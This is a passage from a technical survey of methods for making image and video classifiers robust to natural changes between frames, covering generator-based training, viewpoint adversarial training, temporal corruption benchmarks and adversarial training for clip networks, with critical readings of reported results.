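Shifting a photograph leaves an empty strip at one edge, where a real camera would show more of the scene. Engstrom and colleagues filled this strip with black. A CIFAR-10 network trained on random shifts and rotations with black edges correctly classified 59.9% of pictures under the worst combination of shift and rotation when the edges were black, but only 40.6% when a mirror image of the picture filled the gap. This suggests that some of its robustness depended on the black border. Cropping from a larger photograph, as Gu and colleagues did in their tests, avoids the problem for small shifts.

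Depth is harder to imitate. If a camera moves sideways by a distance b, a point at distance Z shifts in the picture by

$$\Delta u=\frac{f\,b}{Z}$$

where f is the focal length measured in pixels. With f = 300 and a movement of 10 centimetres, a fox one metre away shifts by 30 pixels and the trees ten metres behind it by 3. The fox covers some trees and uncovers others, and no shift or rotation of the whole photograph produces that picture. The three numbers also leave out blur, changes of exposure, compression and any movement by the fox itself.

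Engstrom and colleagues did not test their networks on video, and nobody seems to have done so since. Gu and colleagues found that robustness to small shifts correlates closely with robustness to changes between neighbouring frames, but their networks had not received worst-case training. A direct test would take little work for anyone who still has the trained ImageNet networks, because ImageNet-Vid-Robust only requires running them on its frames.

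### Generators that learn a natural change

Nobody can write down a formula that adds snow to a street or moves a lamp in a room, but a neural network can learn such a change from examples. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, put a generator G inside the usual min-max objective:

$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\ell\big(G(x,\delta),\,y;\,w\big)\right]$$

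Here w stands for the classifier's weights, ℓ for the loss and δ for a short code. The generator G takes a picture x and the code and produces a naturally changed picture, such as the same street with more or less snow. The search runs over the code, which had two numbers for small pictures and eight for large ones, rather than over thousands of pixel values. If G(x, δ) = x + δ and the size of δ is limited, the search becomes the ordinary pixel attack.

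Robey and colleagues train the generator on two unlabelled collections of pictures, for instance street signs in clear weather and in snow. The collections need not show the same signs. An encoder splits each picture into its content and a code for the conditions, and a decoder combines the content of a clear picture with a new code. Robey and colleagues then train the classifier on pictures made with the worst of k random codes, a bad code found by following the gradient, or all k random codes. Each variant also includes the ordinary loss on the original picture.

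The main test used street signs with artificial weather at severities from 0 to 5. The generator learned from unlabelled pictures at levels 0 and 2. The classifier then trained on labelled pictures from level 0 and the worst of ten generated versions. The two competing methods had labels for both levels, which gave them an advantage. The table shows accuracy at level 5, which is much more severe than anything in the training data.

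| Condition | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, pixel changes | Worst of ten codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% |
| Haze | 47.5% | 53.4% | 70.1% |
| Loss of colour | 78.8% | 64.9% | 89.4% |
| Rain | 66.9% | 60.5% | 74.8% |

The gains seem to come more from the generator than from the search for the worst code. On house numbers that changed from dark to bright, Robey and colleagues varied k, the number of random codes tried. With k = 1, keeping the worst code and training on all codes are the same method, yet the two runs reached 81.2% and 81.7%, so differences of at least half a point can arise by chance. Keeping the worst of 20 codes gave the best result, 83.2%, which is 1.5 to 2 points above the runs with a single random code. Gradient searches of five or more steps did worse, at between 75.6% and 79.9%. The paper's large gains on corrupted ImageNet photographs,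 such as a rise from 26.9% to 53.0% on brightened ones, came from random codes without any search.

The search may also have been weaker than intended. The text describes choosing the worst code separately for each picture, but the printed pseudocode sums the loss over a whole batch and keeps the set of codes with the highest total. In a batch of 64 pictures with independent losses, this would raise the average loss only about an eighth as much as choosing separately for each picture.

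Real frames often combine several changes, and generators can be chained to imitate this. Robey and colleagues applied a fog generator and then a contrast generator, and accuracy on photographs with both changes rose from 8.4% to 23.2%. However, these generators change the conditions while keeping the camera and objects in place. Between neighbouring frames, the camera or objects usually move, but a third of a second is too short for the weather to change. The experiments used still pictures, and the summary of results in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which reprints the work as a chapter, includes no video test.

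### Learning from pairs

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, train their generator on pairs of pictures, an original and a changed version of it. An encoder receives both and compresses the difference into a code z. A decoder g then has to rebuild the changed picture from the original and the code. Training also keeps the codes close to a normal distribution, so that codes of moderate length stand for plausible changes. The allowed set for a picture x is everything that the decoder can produce from codes up to a length ε:

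$$\mathcal{S}(x)=\{\,g(z,x) : \|z\|\le\epsilon\,\}$$

Wong and Kolter prove that if this training succeeds, the set contains a close match for each real change and assigns such changes high probability. The first property makes the set suitable for worst-case training, and the second makes it suitable for random augmentation.

The experiments tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 12 artificial corruptions, including fog, blur and pixelation. The last column below shows accuracy when an attacker picks the worst code with a length of at most 3.9, the median among real examples.

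| Training | Original | The 12 corruptions | Three new corruptions | Worst code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% |
| Adversarial, pixel changes | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 50.7% |
| Corrupted pictures | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% |
| Random codes | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% |
| Worst codes | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% |

Training on random generator codes gave almost the same accuracy on actual corruptions as training on the worst codes. Searching for the worst codes helped mainly against an attacker who uses the same generator, and flicker between video frames involves no such attacker.

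A second experiment is closer to video because it used real changes in lighting. The network had to label the material at every pixel in photographs of a thousand scenes, each taken under 25 different lights. Training under a single light gave an accuracy of 37.2% on pictures with other lighting. Worst codes raised this to 41.7% and random codes to 41.5%, but training directly on the real photographs reached 45.2%. Worst codes did better than the real photographs only under attack, with 35.4% against 27.1% at the largest code length. Where real examples of a change exist, training on them may therefore work better than using a generator that has learned from them.

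One reason may be that the generator only approximates the changes. Wong and Kolter report an average error of 0.006 between a real relit photograph and the closest picture in the generator's set. If this is a mean squared error with pixel values from 0 to 1, a typical pixel is off by about 20 of 255 brightness levels, while pixel attacks are usually limited to changes of 8.

None of their experiments used video, although it contains an enormous number of suitable pairs, since any two neighbouring frames form one. A generator trained on such pairs could learn movement, blur and exposure together and then apply them to single photographs. It would also have to generate the background that a moving object uncovers, which is much harder than changing the light in a fixed scene.

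### Searching over camera positions

A 3D model of an object solves the problem of depth. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses neural radiance fields, networks that learn the colour and density of every point in space from photographs taken at known positions. A program can then render the object from positions that were never photographed. For training, the researchers built a collection of 1,000 synthetic objects from 100 ImageNet classes and kept one object in ten for testing.

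Six numbers describe a viewpoint v, three for the camera's rotation and three for its position. The search looks for a whole distribution p of bad viewpoints for each object and not just a single one:

$$\min_{W}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{p(v_i)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{p(v_i)}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_W(\mathcal{R}(v_i)),y_i)\big]+\lambda\,\mathcal{H}(p(v_i))\Big]$$

Here, f is the classifier with weights W, R(vᵢ) is the rendered picture of object i, and H is the entropy, which grows as the distribution spreads out. The entropy term keeps the search from settling on one view. An object can have separate regions of bad viewpoints, so Ruan and colleagues build p from 15 bell-shaped clusters, whereas an earlier method, ViewFool, used one.

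In each round, the search draws 100 viewpoints, renders them, and moves the clusters towards those with a high loss. This avoids sending gradients through the renderer, which would take too much memory. Each object gets 50 rounds at the start, or 5,000 renderings. Later passes through the data save time by updating only one object per class, for ten rounds. Objects of one class tend to have similar high-loss viewpoints, so half of the time the program uses the distribution of another object in the class. The training data contains 32 ordinary ImageNet photographs for every rendered picture.

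The table gives accuracy on photographs and on the worst views that the 15-cluster search found for the test objects. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, a newer type of network than ResNet-50.

| Extra training pictures | ResNet-50: photographs | Worst views | ViT-B/16: photographs | Worst views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 9.0% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| Typical views | 85.8% | 19.3% | 92.8% | 46.5% |
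| Random views | 85.8% | 33.5% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
| Worst views, one cluster | 85.7% | 58.8% | 92.7% | 82.0% |
| Worst views, 15 clusters | 85.7% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 83.1% |

The search clearly helped here, as the ResNet-50 scored 26 points higher with it than with random views. Accuracy on ordinary photographs didn't fall, probably because they made up a large share of the training data, which they did not in worst-frame fine-tuning.

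Ruan and colleagues also tested the ResNet-50 on real pictures, including some from Objectron, a collection of videos that each show one object. The Objectron test is the only one on real video found for the approaches in this section.

| Objectron class | Ordinary training | Viewpoint training |
|---|---|---|
| Shoe | 76.3% | 76.7% |
| Camera | 81.4% | 86.9% |
| Mug | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Chair | 38.8% | 39.8% |
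| Computer | 60.2% | 63.4% |

The average gain is 2.3 points, compared with 50.6 on the worst renderings. On CO3D, another collection of real objects seen from many angles, accuracy rose from 64.7% to 66.0%, while training on random views gave 64.9%. I would expect a smaller gain here because people seldom film objects from the worst possible angle. But even on chairs, where there was plenty of room for improvement, accuracy rose only one point, so much of what the network learned may apply only to rendered objects.

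These figures are accuracies on single pictures, so they do not show whether the network's predictions flicker less between frames. Objectron consists of videos, so anyone with the network could measure its worst-frame accuracy on those videos.

The search also covers a much wider range of viewpoints than a short window of video frames, because it lets the camera circle the whole object. Someone who walks past a chair two metres away at 1.5 metres per second moves half a metre in a third of a second, which changes the viewing angle by about 14 degrees. A search that matched video more closely would start from a random view and look for the worst one within about 15 degrees of it. The rendered objects are also rigid, so the method leaves out movements such as a fox turning its head. It also leaves out blur and changes of exposure.

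When the range is wide, a search for the highest loss also tends to select views where the label is correct but the image no longer shows enough to justify it. For example, *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) shows a painting whose structure disappears from two particular viewpoints. The same study found unstable viewpoints when testing nine large pretrained networks, including CLIP, so newer training has not eliminated them.

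*Omniview-Tuning* (2024) applies viewpoint training to networks such as CLIP. It changed 6.6 million of the 151 million weights in a small version of CLIP. Accuracy on a benchmark of difficult rendered views rose by 22.4 points to 59.5%, and ImageNet accuracy rose by 1.3 points. The benchmark comes from the 2023 work by Ruan and colleagues, where ViT-B/16 with viewpoint training scored 75.5% and the best ordinary network scored 29.4%. The benchmark's 1,000 synthetic objects appear to be the ones used in the viewpoint training, which would make that comparison too favourable to the training. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), a second paper on the method, adds a version with a mathematical guarantee.

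### 3D reconstruction and video generators

Radiance fields need many photographs of each object, which rules out most existing datasets. In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead started from a single photograph. They searched for 3D changes that mislead models which answer questions about pictures, and reproduced the resulting views with real objects. They used these views to test models, and training on them would be the obvious next step.

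The most relevant recent result is evidence against searching for the worst case. In *Gaussian Splatting is an Effective Data Generator for 3D Object Detection*, Zanjani, Abati and colleagues (2025) reconstruct driving scenes as clouds of small coloured blobs, which a computer can render quickly, and place additional objects in them. Training on the extra pictures improved a detector considerably. Choosing placements that maximised the detector's loss, or that hid much of the object, did not make the method more efficient. Varying the objects' positions mattered more than varying their appearance. The study adds objects to scenes rather than modelling changes between frames, but it suggests that random variety may be enough once the generated pictures are realistic.

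Video generators could in principle produce a whole window of frames from one photograph. *Probing into Camera Control of Video Models* (2026) steers several generators along chosen camera paths and measures how closely the videos follow those paths and how good they look. A training program could copy the photograph's label to every generated frame and train on the frame with the highest loss. It could also generate the frames once and reuse them instead of running the generator at every step. The risk is that a generator gradually turns a fox into a dog, which makes the copied label wrong. Training would then select exactly those frames, because the wrong label would give them the highest loss.

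A brief search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that trains a classifier or detector this way, though some may exist. Researchers use image generators to strengthen adversarial training, as in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), but the aim is still to resist small, deliberate pixel changes.

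## Networks that read whole clips

The methods so far train networks that process one picture at a time. A network that recognises actions usually processes a clip, a short series of frames, and gives the whole clip one label. The correct label can depend on the order of the frames. For example, a clip of someone opening a door shows someone closing it when played backwards. The label can also depend on speed, since a walk played at double speed may look like a run.

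A network that reads whole clips should ignore only changes that leave the label correct. In the worst-case objective, the allowed set A(x) for a clip x can therefore include the same clip with a blurred or missing frame, but not the reversed clip, because reversal can change the action. A network trained to give the same answer for every ordering of the frames would give opening and closing a door the same label.

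*Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?* (He, Boo and Yoon, 2026) trains models that answer questions about video. The training adds artificial weather, glare, obstructions or camera shake to a clip, shuffles its frames, and rewards the model for giving the same reasoning and answer as for the original clip. Expecting the same answer after shuffling makes sense if the question is whether a street is foggy, but not if it is whether the camera turned left or right. The training sets aside clips that are too difficult for the model at the time, which may remove some questions that depend on frame order.

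Many tests would not reveal the damage, because the frames often show what the action is regardless of their order. Frames of a swimming pool, for example, suggest swimming even when shuffled. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for video classifiers, including one that shuffles the frames, on Kinetics-400, a standard collection of human actions. Its figures for accuracy under attack and attack success imply an average accuracy on unattacked clips of about 74%, with or without shuffling. According to *Robust Test-time Video-Text Retrieval* (2026), an earlier benchmark called TemRobBench found that large video-and-text models often ignore motion.

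### Damaged frames in the middle of an action

Brief damage to a clip rarely changes its label. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Temporal Action Detection Models Against Temporal Corruptions*, studied networks that find actions in long videos and report when each one starts and ends. They used five kinds of damage:

- black frames, as after a short loss of connection
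- motion blur
- overexposure
- an object that blocks the camera
- packet loss, which garbles parts of the picture

The damage affects the central 1%, 5% or 10% of the frames in each action. In a five-second action at 30 frames per second, 1% is one or two frames and 10% is 15. The rest of the video stays clean, so a person can still tell what happens and when.

On THUMOS14, a collection of sports videos, Zeng and colleagues counted a detection as correct if its label was right and its overlap with the true time span (the shared time divided by the total time covered) was above 0.5. The detectors lost between 9.6 and 25.9 points of mean average precision, averaged over all kinds and amounts of damage. E2E-TAD lost the most, falling from 56.4 to 30.6.

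Black frames did by far the most harm. When they replaced 10% of each action, the score of TriDet, the most accurate detector on clean video, fell from 75.2 to 23.6. Motion blur is much closer to what happens between the frames of an ordinary video, and the same amount of it lowered the score only to 67.8.

Most of the additional errors were in timing. For TriDet, the precision lost to badly placed boundaries rose from 5.5 to 8.1 points, while the loss from wrong labels hardly changed. Suppose a dive lasts from second 10 to second 14, and a black frame in the middle makes the detector report two dives of two seconds each. Both labels are right, but each detection covers only half the true span, so neither counts as correct.

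To find the most harmful position, Zeng and colleagues moved five black frames through each action in steps of 10% of its length. Precision fell most when the frames were at the centre. Near the start or end, they raised precision above its level on clean video, probably because the detectors identified them as the boundary of the action. The benchmark therefore places the damage at the centre, and damage at random moments would lower precision less.

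The losses on ActivityNet, a larger collection of everyday activities, were mostly smaller, but two detectors that used features from the pretrained network TSP lost unusually large amounts with only 1% of the frames damaged. A version of TriDet fell from 36.7 to between 20.6 and 22.2, and ActionFormer fell from 36.5 to about 30, whatever the kind of damage. Detectors with other features lost at most 2.3 points. A slight blur should do less harm than a black frame, so some of the loss may come from a difference in how the researchers computed the features for the damaged videos. Running undamaged videos through the same process would settle this.

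### FrameDrop and a penalty on timing

Zeng and colleagues also propose a training method. It has two parts, a way of damaging clips called FrameDrop and a consistency loss. One training step works as follows:

1. Divide the video into pairs, each made up of an action and the background next to it.
2. In each pair, pick one frame at random and replace it with a black frame.
3. Run the original and the damaged video through the detector.
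4. For each true action, take the K detections from each version whose midpoints are closest to the action's midpoint.
5. Compute the overlap of each of these detections with the true action. This gives a list of K overlaps for each version.
6. Average the two lists and penalise the distance of each list from the average.

With p_c for the overlaps from the damaged video, p_d for those from the original and p_t for their average, the penalty is

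$$L_{\text{TRC}}=\tfrac12\big(\mathrm{KL}[p_t\,\|\,p_c]+\mathrm{KL}[p_t\,\|\,p_d]\big)$$

This loss compares two versions of the same moment, so it does not discourage real changes the way a penalty on differences between neighbouring frames does. But it can still be zero when the detections are bad. The KL divergence normally compares lists of numbers that each add up to 1. If the program rescales the overlaps to meet this condition, overlaps of 0.8 and 0.4 on the original video and 0.4 and 0.2 on the damaged one give a penalty of zero, although the second pair is much worse.

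FrameDrop samples the damage instead of searching for the worst case. An exact search for the most harmful black frame in a 300-frame clip would have to test 300 versions. Always damaging the centre would avoid this search, but it might teach the detector where to expect damage. A related experiment suggests this risk is real. When Zeng and colleagues placed black frames only inside actions, the TemporalMaxer detector gained 5.8 points on damaged video but lost 1.4 on clean video. When they also placed black frames in the background, it gained 4.1 points on damaged video and 0.3 on clean video.

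The table shows mean average precision on THUMOS14 before and after the full method. I3D and VideoMAEv2 are pretrained networks that supply the detectors with features.

| Detector and features | Clean, before | Clean, after | Damaged, before | Damaged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TemporalMaxer, I3D | 60.7 | 61.0 | 47.8 | 52.0 |
| TriDet, I3D | 61.3 | 62.6 | 51.7 | 54.1 |
| ActionFormer, I3D | 61.5 | 61.6 | 50.6 | 54.0 |
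| TriDet, VideoMAEv2 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 61.1 | 68.3 |
| ActionFormer, VideoMAEv2 | 73.8 | 74.1 | 58.3 | 68.3 |

Black frames are used in both training and testing, which inflates the results. For TriDet with VideoMAEv2, precision rose by 13.0 points on black frames and by an average of 5.7 points on the other four kinds of damage. The second figure is a better estimate of the benefit on unanticipated damage, and it is still a substantial gain. Training on motion blur instead raised the average over all five kinds by only 1.7 points and hardly helped with black frames.

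FrameDrop alone raised the same detector's precision on damaged video from 61.1 to 65.5, and adding the consistency loss raised it to 68.3. When a squared difference replaced the KL divergence in that loss, precision was 62.8, lower than with FrameDrop alone.

On ActivityNet, the method added only 0.2 to 2.1 points on damaged video, and three of the four detectors became slightly worse on clean video.

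### Training on the strongest attacks

One can search for the worst-case perturbation if it changes pixel values instead of removing frames. In *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, Kinfu and Vidal (2022) applied ordinary adversarial training to a network that reads whole clips. They used UCF101, which has 13,320 videos of 101 actions, and a network pretrained on a much larger video collection.

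They first looked for the settings that make the attack strongest. For each limit ε on the change to a pixel value, they varied the step size α and the number of steps and measured how far the loss rose. The best step size was about

$$\hat\alpha\approx 0.2\,(\epsilon+1)$$

For a limit of 8, this gives steps of 1.8. Much smaller steps hardly raised the loss, and larger ones also weakened the attack. The table shows accuracy on clean clips and under the strongest attack at three limits, for networks trained in different ways.

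| Training | Clean | Attack, ε = 4 | Attack, ε = 8 | Attack, ε = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3% | 2.7% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| ε = 8, best step size | 28.8% | 20.5% | 13.9% | 10.6% |
| ε = 8, half the best step size | 72.9% | 40.0% | 19.5% | 11.0% |
| ε = 8, steps of 8 | 64.1% | 39.9% | 23.3% | 13.6% |
| ε = 4, steps of 4 | 70.1% | 40.5% | 19.9% | 12.8% |
| ε grows from 0 to 12 | 61.1% | 42.2% | 29.2% | 21.0% |
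| ε shrinks from 12 to 0 | 47.8% | 24.4% | 11.5% | 6.6% |

The network trained on the strongest attacks had the lowest clean accuracy. Even against the attack used in its training, it scored only 13.9%, compared with 23.3% for the network trained with steps that were too large. A trade-off between accuracy and robustness can't explain this, because the network was worse at both. The result resembles the failure of training with the worst-frame loss, which also used the hardest inputs from the start.

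Kinfu and Vidal conclude more generally that training with a smaller limit than the one used in the test gives a more robust network. Their results only partly support this. Under attacks with a limit of 8, the network trained with a limit of 4 was right 19.9% of the time, less often than the one trained with a limit of 8 and steps of 8. Step size made a larger difference than the limit.

The clearest improvement came from starting without attacks and raising the limit to 12 during training. The opposite order used the same range of limits and ended with clean clips, but its clean accuracy was 13 points lower. Early training on strong attacks therefore seems to do damage that later training on easier examples doesn't repair. Even with the better order, clean accuracy was 31 points below that of ordinary training. The gap between training and validation accuracy also widened as the limit grew,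 so the network was increasingly fitting its training clips without learning to resist attacks on new ones.

Kinfu and Vidal report much higher accuracy when a second network cleans each clip before classification. Accuracy was 81.6% on unattacked clips and 59.8% under attack at a limit of 8. But the attacks targeted only the classifier, and an attacker who also knew about the cleaning network could probably lower accuracy further.

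None of these tests used natural damage. The closest was a flickering attack, which shifts the colour of each whole frame slightly, as an unsteady lamp might. Kinfu and Vidal trained a network on four other attacks, which alter patches, borders or selected frames, and adjusted how often each attack appeared according to the network's losses. On 100 test videos, its accuracy under flickering was 53.1%, compared with 42.3% for the ordinary network, and its accuracy on clean videos fell by less than one point. The benefit under real lighting could be much smaller, because the attack's colour shifts are chosen to mislead the network and a lamp's are not.

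### Attacks that change where a network looks

An attack can also have a goal other than raising the loss. In *Improve Video Representation with Temporal Adversarial Augmentation*, Duan, Fan and colleagues (2023) observe that clip networks often base their answer on a few frames. In one of their examples, a person lifts an object and then holds it up. The ordinary network relies mainly on the frames that show the lifting, misses the holding and mislabels the clip.

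Their program uses class activation mapping, which estimates from the gradients how much each frame contributes to the score of a class. It ranks the frames of a clip by this contribution and selects the N lowest. It then changes the pixels, within a limit, to increase

$$L_C=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat X^{C}_{\pi i}$$

where each term is the rescaled contribution of one selected frame. This makes the network pay more attention to frames it had neglected. Training then minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary losses on the original clip x and the altered clip x′:

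$$\alpha\,L(\theta,x,y)+(1-\alpha)\,L(\theta,x',y)$$

The best value of α was 0.7, so most of the weight stays on the original clip. During training, the two kinds of clip also pass through separate batch-normalisation layers, and afterwards the network uses only the layers for original clips. Fine-tuning took 15 passes through the data. It needed 15% to 25% more computation than ordinary training for the two networks that Duan and colleagues measured.

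Selecting frames may matter less than the description suggests. Duan and colleagues set N to 8 or 16 depending on clip length, and their clips have 8 or 16 frames. If N equals the number of frames, the program selects all of them. Increasing the average could still spread attention more evenly, because the program measures each contribution relative to the largest.

The tests suit the question because the labels depend on time. The Something-Something collection shows people doing things to objects, and its labels describe only the movement, not the object or the scene. On its first version, clean accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.3 points for four networks that read eight frames. On Diving48, a collection of dives, the gains were 0.6 to 0.8 points. These are averages over three runs, so chance is a less likely explanation than it would be for single runs.

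Some of the gain may come from additional training, because the ablation for one network, TSM, has no control trained for 15 more passes on ordinary clips alone. Fine-tuning on ordinary attacks, which raise the classification loss, added 0.5 points, while fine-tuning on the attention-based attacks added 1.3. At least 0.8 points therefore seem to come from basing the attacks on attention instead of classification loss. Training from random weights with ordinary attacks lowered accuracy by 1.1 points.

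Duan and colleagues also tested clips with artificial noise, blur, snow and changed brightness, and describe the results as greater robustness. For a network called TPN, the figures on the first version of Something-Something were:

| Test clips | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 48.0% | 49.1% | 1.1 points |
| Gaussian noise | 24.7% | 25.7% | 1.0 |
| Defocus blur | 24.7% | 25.7% | 1.0 |
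| Snow | 13.6% | 15.1% | 1.5 |
| Brightness | 19.5% | 20.8% | 1.3 |

The method made the network slightly more accurate, by about as much on damaged clips as on clean ones, so it hardly reduced the network's sensitivity to natural damage. Snow still lowered accuracy by 34.0 points, compared with 34.4 before.

### Making attacks on clips faster

Attacks on clips take a lot of computation because each gradient step runs through every frame. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use only one step in *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain*. Single-step training alone gives weak protection, so their method, VFAT-WS, also changes each clip in other ways.

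It first splits every frame into a blurred version, X_LF, and the fine detail that the blur removes, X_HF. It then moves the detail by N frames and adds it back:

$$X'=\mathrm{Shift}(X_{HF},N)+X_{LF}$$

With N = 6, a frame combines the coarse picture of a skier with the skier's fine detail from six frames away. The coarse movement keeps its order, so the network can still tell opening from closing. The shift makes fine detail a less reliable clue, and Wang and colleagues argue that attacks mostly exploit such detail. For actions that depend on small, quick movements, such as finger movements, the shift could remove information the network needs.

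The program makes a weakly altered version this way and a strongly altered one with more blur, a longer shift and detail mixed in from other videos. It attacks both with a single gradient step. The ordinary loss applies to the weak version with and without the attack. A consistency loss, weighted four times as heavily, pulls the predictions for both attacked versions towards the prediction for the unattacked weak version.

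The claimed training speedup of nearly 490% compares VFAT-WS, which took 40 minutes on UCF101, with OUD, a slow earlier defence that took 236 minutes. The standard method, adversarial training with several gradient steps, took 99 minutes, so VFAT-WS was about 2.5 times as fast.

For the same network, clean accuracy was 44.2% with VFAT-WS, 40.0% with standard adversarial training and 50.4% with ordinary training. On HMDB-51, a smaller collection, the three figures were 36.7%, 15.4% and 37.1%. In both tests, VFAT-WS gave lower clean accuracy than ordinary training, but the loss was smaller than with standard adversarial training. For one other network, a transformer tested on UCF101, clean accuracy was 1.8 points higher with VFAT-WS than with ordinary training.

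Under AutoAttack, a combination of strong attacks, accuracy on UCF101 at a limit of 10 was 39.2% with VFAT-WS and 24.3% with standard adversarial training. Two other results cast doubt on the size of this gain. On HMDB-51, the network with standard adversarial training classified 15.4% of clean clips correctly, but 27.3% of clips under a different attack with the same limit. An attack should not make a network more accurate, so the two tests may have used different clips or preparation. VFAT-WS also lost less than two points on UCF101 when the AutoAttack limit rose from 10 to 16. This could be real robustness, or the attack could have failed to find changes that would fool the network, as attacks at first did against adversarial logit pairing.

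Wang and colleagues also report that VFAT-WS resists natural kinds of damage better than OUD and single-step adversarial training do. Their chart has no printed values and leaves out the network with ordinary training. That network is six points more accurate on clean clips, so it could also be more accurate on damaged ones.

### Video models in 2026

The newest comparison covers only deliberate attacks. Plinskiy and colleagues ran attacks with a usual limit of 8 on 100 videos from Kinetics-400. UniFormerV2 had the highest clean accuracy, 86.7%, but classified only 27.0% of attacked clips correctly. TAdaFormer, which adapts its filters to each frame, had the highest accuracy under attack, 40.4%. TSM, an older network, was 24 points less accurate than UniFormerV2 on clean clips and slightly more accurate under attack. With 100 videos, differences of a few points between networks mean little,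 but high clean accuracy clearly doesn't guarantee resistance to attacks.

*VCR-Bench* tests defences that alter the clip before classification, so its comparison does not measure the effect of adversarial training. One defence replaces each pixel with its median over neighbouring frames. This might remove brief natural damage, but it lowered accuracy under one standard attack from 5.2% to 3.8%. The attack can change every frame, so the neighbouring frames contain little clean information.

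Under natural kinds of damage, accuracy and robustness seem to go together more closely. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) tests five pretrained video networks on EGTEA, a set of cooking videos filmed from the cook's point of view. It measures retention, the accuracy on damaged clips divided by the accuracy on clean ones. The table omits elastic distortion, which bends the whole picture and severely affected every network. The last column compares each network's internal features for the clean and damaged clips, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

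| Network | Clean accuracy | Retention | Similarity of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 79.2% | 0.972 | 0.944 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 74.7% | 0.939 | 0.934 |
| V-JEPA 1 | 64.3% | 0.931 | 0.941 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 54.0% | 0.902 | 0.822 |
| VideoPrism | 34.1% | 0.704 | 0.994 |

The V-JEPA networks learned by predicting hidden parts of videos, without adversarial training. The best of them lost only about 3% of its accuracy on average. Its accuracy was 62.9% at the highest severity, with elastic distortion included, so heavy damage remains a problem.

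The last column shows a risk of training with a consistency loss on features. VideoPrism's features changed least, yet it lost the largest share of its accuracy. Its features for different actions may lie so close together that even a tiny change in them changes the predicted action. A penalty on the absolute change in features would then be small even when the prediction changes.

Models that answer questions about video lose more. He and colleagues built PVRBench, a set of about 9,000 videos and 52,000 questions with artificial weather, lighting, obstructions and camera motion. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro lost 11% to 17% of their accuracy, and open models lost up to 35%. Training with the consistency reward raised accuracy by at least 24% over the original models. He and colleagues also report gains on clean video. Newer models may cope better.

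All this damage is artificial. *Robust Test-time Video-Text Retrieval* criticises an earlier benchmark for applying image corruptions to each frame separately, which does not capture how damage affects motion. PVRBench keeps its effects consistent from one frame to the next, so its rain and shadows behave more like real ones.

None of these benchmarks measures flicker in unmodified video. A clip network can also flicker on live video, where it processes overlapping clips and its prediction may change when the clip starts one frame later. Researchers could adapt worst-frame accuracy by shifting the start of each test clip by up to ten frames in either direction and counting the clip as correct only if the network is right for every starting point. This would need no artificial damage and no new labels, provided that the same action continues throughout the shifted clips.
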